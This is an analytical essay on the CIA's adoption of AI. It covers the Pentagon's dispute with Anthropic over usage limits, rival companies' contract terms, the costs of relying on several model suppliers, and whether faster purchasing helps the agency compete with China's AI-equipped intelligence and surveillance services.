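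The government's best argument is that Amodei isn't accountable to the public, which can vote out a president and has a Congress that can change the law. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. A CIA officer trying to save a source from arrest can't wait for a company's lawyers to return a call. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

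The limits can also be vague. Suppose the CIA buys phone location records to find a foreign spy's contacts, and the data includes records of 50,000 Americans. The agency's lawyers might call the search lawful foreign intelligence work, while a supplier might call it mass surveillance. If five suppliers each defined mass surveillance differently, officers would have to remember which models they could use on which files.

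In his emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's Amodei argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. A company that has tested a model for months may know its weaknesses better than a customer does.

Under either argument, the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Accountability to voters is a good reason for the government to refuse terms it dislikes, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth demanded in his announcement. Lin's ruling is persuasive on that point.

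The government's argument is stronger when there is no good alternative supplier. If one company's model were far better than the rest, that company could in effect decide, through its usage policy, what a US intelligence agency was able to do. The CIA can reduce that risk by buying from several companies.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI allow

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. The day before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that the company would seek the same two limits as Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Under the terms in the excerpts OpenAI published, the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI soon added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

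These limits resemble Anthropic's but rely more on existing law. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons, the limit in OpenAI's published excerpts would loosen too, while Anthropic's would not. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Although he was criticising a direct competitor, he was right that the wording matters.

Google and xAI are harder to compare because their classified contracts don't appear to be public. Google's published AI principles ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance until the company dropped that pledge in February 2025. Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" wording in all Pentagon AI contracts, so both companies have presumably accepted it for military work. Hegseth also told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

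The CIA signs its own contracts and has not said what limits they contain. Anthropic's two restrictions would probably have affected little of its daily work. An analyst summarising Indonesian newspapers, for example, is neither surveilling Americans nor using weapons. The restriction on surveillance could matter more for large purchased datasets that happen to include Americans.

### What using several suppliers involves

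On April 9, the day after the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit what it does with AI and was looking to buy from several vendors, GovExec reported. He didn't mention Anthropic, and his remark doesn't show that the CIA had depended on it.

Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the lead in AI changes every month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude was deeply integrated into the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sensors for troops. Michael said that by September, Maven had been running on other models for months. Switching a large system is therefore possible, though the government hasn't published the cost.

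An agency that wants to switch suppliers easily needs a common interface, a layer of software between its programs and the models. Programs send every request in one format, and the interface translates it into the format each supplier's model requires. Without this layer, programmers would have to rewrite each program built for Claude. The CIA's plan to offer "models as a service" could provide such an interface, because many programs would already send their requests to one place.

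The prompts still need work because programmers often spend weeks adjusting instructions until a particular model reliably does what they want, and another model may respond differently to the same words. For example, it might drop the report number from a citation or refuse to translate a threat that the old model translated. AI agents are harder to move because they also use search and other tools, and a new model may choose the wrong tool or fill in the wrong date.

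A restriction could also affect the search index, which stores the CIA's reports as lists of numbers produced by an embedding model. If the CIA loses that model, it has to process every report again with a new one, because numbers from different embedding models aren't comparable. It can keep the existing lists if it replaces only the model that writes answers.

Somebody has to test each new version of a model in every program approved to use it. Suppose the CIA has 40 programs, approves three models for each, and receives six new versions of each model a year. That makes 720 rounds of testing. At two hours each, they would take one person 36 40-hour weeks. The agency could save time by testing backup models only twice a year, but it might then not discover a problem until it needs the backup.

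Security approvals add to the cost. If two models run in the same approved cloud, most of the paperwork may cover both, while models in different clouds need separate reviews. But a dispute with the cloud company could then cut off both models in a shared cloud. For its most important programs, the CIA could send a small share of ordinary requests to a second model in another cloud, so that officers would know before an emergency that it worked.

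Michael, who had helped run the dispute and so was hardly neutral, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. A different official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. That official blamed missing features more than the government's choice of models, because GenAI.mil couldn't connect to an inbox or let users build agents. An agency that spends all its effort on making models interchangeable could neglect the connections to other software that make them useful.

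### If every supplier sets the same limits

Having several suppliers protects the CIA if one goes bankrupt, falls behind or changes its terms. It also helps if the government bans a supplier, which is how civilian agencies lost Claude in February. It helps much less if all the suppliers object to the same use.

Suppose each of four companies has a 10 percent chance of refusing a particular request. If they decide independently, all four will refuse only once in 10,000 requests. But AI companies recruit from the same small group of researchers and face similar pressure from their staff. More than 100 Google workers asked their company for limits like Anthropic's, according to Fortune, and workers at Microsoft and Amazon made related demands. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic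 PBC v. United States Department of War*. With these shared influences, the chance that all four refuse could be much closer to one in ten.

The CIA could then run a model whose maker publishes the weights, though the licence might also restrict its use and the model might be less capable. It could pay for a model built to its own specifications, but that would take far longer than six months. Congress could also write the limits into law, which would address the government's complaint that unelected executives were setting them. Companies could still refuse to sell unless Congress also forced them to sell.

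The right choice would depend on why the companies had refused. If they all thought a use was lawful but immoral, elected officials would have a reasonable claim to overrule them or find another way. If they all said their models made too many mistakes to choose targets, the CIA would have reason to doubt any model it got by other means.

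## Would faster adoption help the CIA compete with China?

CIA officials cite China as their main reason for adopting technology faster. In Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025), Michael Ellis called the country "the existential threat to American security". He said the agency would make a particular effort to help US companies keep a decisive lead in AI, chips, biotechnology and batteries. In September 2026, he told a cybersecurity conference that the outcome would depend on "who has the superior technology", MeriTalk reported.

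In his June 2026 speech, Director John Ratcliffe said it would be fair to describe the capabilities of frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to the CIA text. The comparison may reasonably convey how much damage an AI-run cyberattack could do, but it is misleading about how long a lead lasts. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years, and other countries needed huge plants to make their own. By contrast, anyone with access to a model's files can copy them, and several Chinese companies publish theirs.

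Ratcliffe's Chinese counterpart, Chen Yixin, is worried about the same technology. Chen heads the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not allege that anyone had used them against China. Intelligence chiefs have an interest in stressing threats, but Chen had no reason to flatter American products. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the ministry's further warning that foreigners can use AI to spy on China.

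In April, Ellis cited a doubling of the CIA's foreign intelligence reporting on technology as a sign of progress. These reports can cover semiconductors, cloud computing or research abroad, according to GovExec. Legal Tech Monitor dates the doubling to 2025, and if that is right, the 2026 acquisition framework can't have caused it. Ellis gave no starting figure, and it may have been low, since he had said that US intelligence had not watched technological and economic targets well enough in the past, according to The Washington Times (2025). Officers could also have written the reports without any AI.

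Officials tend to merge three claims that could each be true without the others: that American companies build better AI models than Chinese companies do, that the CIA uses AI more than Chinese intelligence services do, and that the CIA benefits more from AI than those services do.

### Whose companies build the best models?

In late 2026 the strongest public models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models were some months behind. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* described "a three-month gap". The lead may be longer for spy agencies that get models before the public does, as the National Security Agency did with Mythos.

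American officials say China has kept the gap small partly through distillation, in which a company sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This saves a lot of the work of producing good training material. But the new model learns only what appears in those answers, and the company still needs chips to train and run it.

Ellis accused China of distilling American models in his April speech. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing so on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. One US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrower gap, Reuters reported in November, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

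Each side has a motive for its explanation, since the American one supports tighter restrictions and the other gives more credit to Chinese engineers. Settling the matter would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers. If distillation explains most of the catching up, US companies could lengthen their lead by blocking it. Otherwise, the CIA should probably plan on a lead of months.

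A short lead makes slow buying more expensive. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, studied requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, sent to companies. Most involved small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. Suppose a Chinese company matches a new American model after three months and a Chinese agency then takes three to six months to buy it. The agency would have it six to nine months after the American release. The CIA's position would depend on how long its own process took:

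| CIA process | Months after release | Position against the Chinese agency |
|---|---|---|
| Old process | 33 | 24 to 27 months behind |
| Six-month purchase, then a nine-month security assessment | 15 | 6 to 9 months behind |
| Six months for everything | 6 | Level, or up to 3 months ahead |

This is a good argument for the framework, except that frontier models mostly reach the CIA through the existing cloud contracts. According to Soong, some arrive that way within ten days. Faster purchasing matters more for the products that companies build around models, such as the imaginary startup's transcription software.

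Beijing may also care less than Washington about having the best model. Chan (2026) told a House committee in *China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge* that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use and were not aiming for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can.

### How much do Chinese intelligence services use AI?

Most of the public evidence is about the PLA, which has its own intelligence organisations, and very little is about the MSS, the CIA's closer equivalent.

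*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report from the security company Recorded Future, examined Chinese military journals, patents and procurement records. The procurement records contained hundreds of likely references to generative AI, but only three were likely attempts to buy it for intelligence work. One buyer wanted a service to collect and analyse internet data, and another wanted to detect disease outbreaks from online information. The third, a shipbuilding institute, wanted tools for processing technical documents, probably using OpenAI's technology. Haver found fifteen more possible cases, but the documents were too vague to confirm them.

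The patents are more ambitious. A research institute belonging to a state-owned arms maker patented a method for adapting ChatGLM, a Chinese model, with data from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite images and other intelligence. The engineers claimed the adapted model could help at every stage of intelligence work, from planning what to collect to evaluating the finished product. A patent doesn't prove that anyone built the system. Training the model on spies' reports would also make it hard to restrict who can access the information in them.

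Companies' claims need similar caution because, as Haver warns, sellers have an incentive to exaggerate. TRS, a Chinese software firm, says its customers for an open-source intelligence model include several defence departments and the PLA's National Defense University. Yet its whole open-source intelligence business earned only about $3.4 million in 2024.

Probasco and colleagues had a much larger collection of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted software to translate Ukrainian documents, recognise foreign leaders' voices, summarise think tank reports and predict social unrest from news and social media. The collection leaves out classified requests, which presumably include the most sensitive intelligence work. A request also doesn't show that a supplier delivered anything.

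Contract awards are somewhat better evidence. The researchers' employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also compiled 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. In total, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and 1,222 of them won only one. Eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state-owned companies or defence research institutions, so the PLA may lean on familiar suppliers much as the CIA did, although the number of one-time winners suggests wide experimentation.

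Even a contract award can be a misleading sign of the PLA's AI adoption. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found that the PLA sought tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of documents from a six-month period. They named Shanxi 100 Trust as the winner of one of the biggest contracts. In February 2026 the PLA banned that company from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified documents, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026).

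Chinese researchers who adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence wrote in 2024 that existing language models hallucinated too much for direct use. China also has a problem that the CIA mostly doesn't, because analysts may become less objective, Haver notes, if they use a model trained to follow Communist Party ideology. For example, a model that treats unification as popular in Taiwan would be unreliable for predicting how the Taiwanese might react to a blockade.

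The best recent information about the MSS concerns chips. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that the ministry had set up a working group under Chen to spy on the chip industry and help Chinese companies smuggle in advanced chips, according to The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). China called the espionage allegations "pure fabrication". The report suggests a shortage of computing power, but it doesn't reveal how much AI the ministry's own officers use. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) reported that officials suspect China-linked hackers of using an AI tool in the November breach and in intrusions at two other departments, but officials have not publicly tied the hackers to the MSS.

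Nobody outside government can say which side's spies use AI more. The CIA's 300 projects and the PLA's 9,000 requests measure different things. Writers in each country worry that their own side is slower. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and found that many of the writers feared the PLA lagged behind the US military in putting AI into service.

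### Spying on a country full of cameras

AI can help CIA officers recruit and run sources. It can search public records for people who might know about a weapons programme, translate a source's documents, or compare the source's story with satellite images.

Faster adoption might also help the CIA with volunteers. On February 12, 2026, three days after announcing the framework, the agency released a video aimed at disillusioned Chinese military officers. A campaign in May 2025 had given instructions in Chinese for contacting the agency securely. Business Recorder (2026) reported that the CIA says it is confident the videos are getting past China's internet controls.

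Suppose such a campaign brings in 10,000 messages, of which 20 are from real volunteers. A model that identifies 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly passes 2 percent of the rest would give officers about 218 messages to examine, including 18 real ones. But the MSS also has language models, and if it used them to send another 100,000 invented messages, the CIA's model would pass about 2,200 false ones in total. Fewer than one in 100 of the messages reaching officers would then be real.

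AI helps China most when a CIA officer meets a source in person. Ellis told Axios in 2025 that Cold War methods of human spying were getting much harder to use, partly because of adversaries' surveillance technology. Probasco and colleagues report that most, if not all, large Chinese cities have dense networks of cameras that can recognise faces and the way people walk. In *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, Olcott (2026) examined more than a dozen procurement documents and found that local police were buying systems to track people and analyse their behaviour in real time.

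The PLA's requests give some idea of what buyers expect. One customer wanted to track at least 350 vehicles at once. Others asked for cameras that could identify a masked face, or a face turned 60 degrees away with up to 97 percent accuracy. Some wanted an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million. If that means false matches, a city that compared a million faces a day with photographs of 500 suspected spies would get fewer than 50 false alarms a day, which a small police team could check. At a rate of one in 100,000, it would get 5,000. Most of the requests were for guarding military bases, and the products may not meet these specifications.

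Recorded video is a further danger. If the MSS arrests a source, it can search months of footage for anyone who repeatedly appeared near the source. Software that police install in 2027 could identify an officer who avoided notice in 2024, because it could recognize the officer's face or walk, which are harder to change than a false name.

Chinese policing is less automated than this may suggest. Cheung and Lau report that most police uses of DeepSeek were still pilots in 2025, that officers used it mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks, and that local forces relied heavily on manpower. The camera networks also hold information that the CIA could steal. Ellis said in April that promoting the agency's hacking centre had already helped it "gain more access to priority targets", though he gave no examples.

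For now, AI probably helps Chinese spy-catchers more than it helps CIA officers working inside China, because the police control the cameras, the phone networks and the streets. Chinese analysts may also gain more than their American counterparts from software that reads public material, since American laboratories and think tanks publish so much. The CIA has more to gain from using AI for hacking and for sorting the intelligence it already collects.

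Faster purchasing could matter a great deal for equipment that officers carry. A device designed to detect or defeat the cameras in use in 2023 might be useless by the time a three-year purchase ended. But buying a better chatbot sooner would do little to make a meeting in Beijing safer. GovExec also noted that advanced AI may push the CIA back towards older spying methods, which leave fewer digital traces.

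### Is purchasing the main constraint?

Sceptics can draw much of their case from statements by the CIA's leaders. Ratcliffe's June speech covered data standards, training and reorganisation as well as contracts, and he said more officers would have to become "as comfortable with lines of code" as with handling sources. Soong thought culture and talent were bigger barriers than technology. Ellis wants a workforce with more technical training, though he said in September that the agency was meeting its hiring goals. According to The Cipher Brief's opinion article on the reforms, success will also depend on whether new products work with agencies' existing systems.

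The same article argues for moving quickly because competitors gain ground with every month of delay. Another reply to the sceptics is that buying a tool late can also delay data repairs, since an office often discovers that its data is a mess only when it tries to use the tool. The CIA also has to buy some of the remedies, such as software for cleaning up records.

Which side is right depends on how long each stage takes. Suppose an office needs 33 months to buy and approve a tool, then 12 to prepare its data and six to train its staff, for a total of 51 months. Cutting purchase and approval to six months reduces the total to 24, which saves far more time than better training could. Data preparation and training then take up 18 of the 24 months, so halving the data work would save six more months, compared with three for halving purchase and approval.

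Slow purchasing was therefore probably the largest obstacle for new companies' products before 2026. If the CIA now really buys most things in six months, data and skills are likely to be larger problems than slow purchasing, as is the shortage of chips for the biggest models on classified networks.

The agency could test whether earlier adoption improves its intelligence on China. It could give a new tool to half of its China analysts, chosen at random, six months before the rest. Blind grading of the two groups' reports would show whether earlier access had helped.
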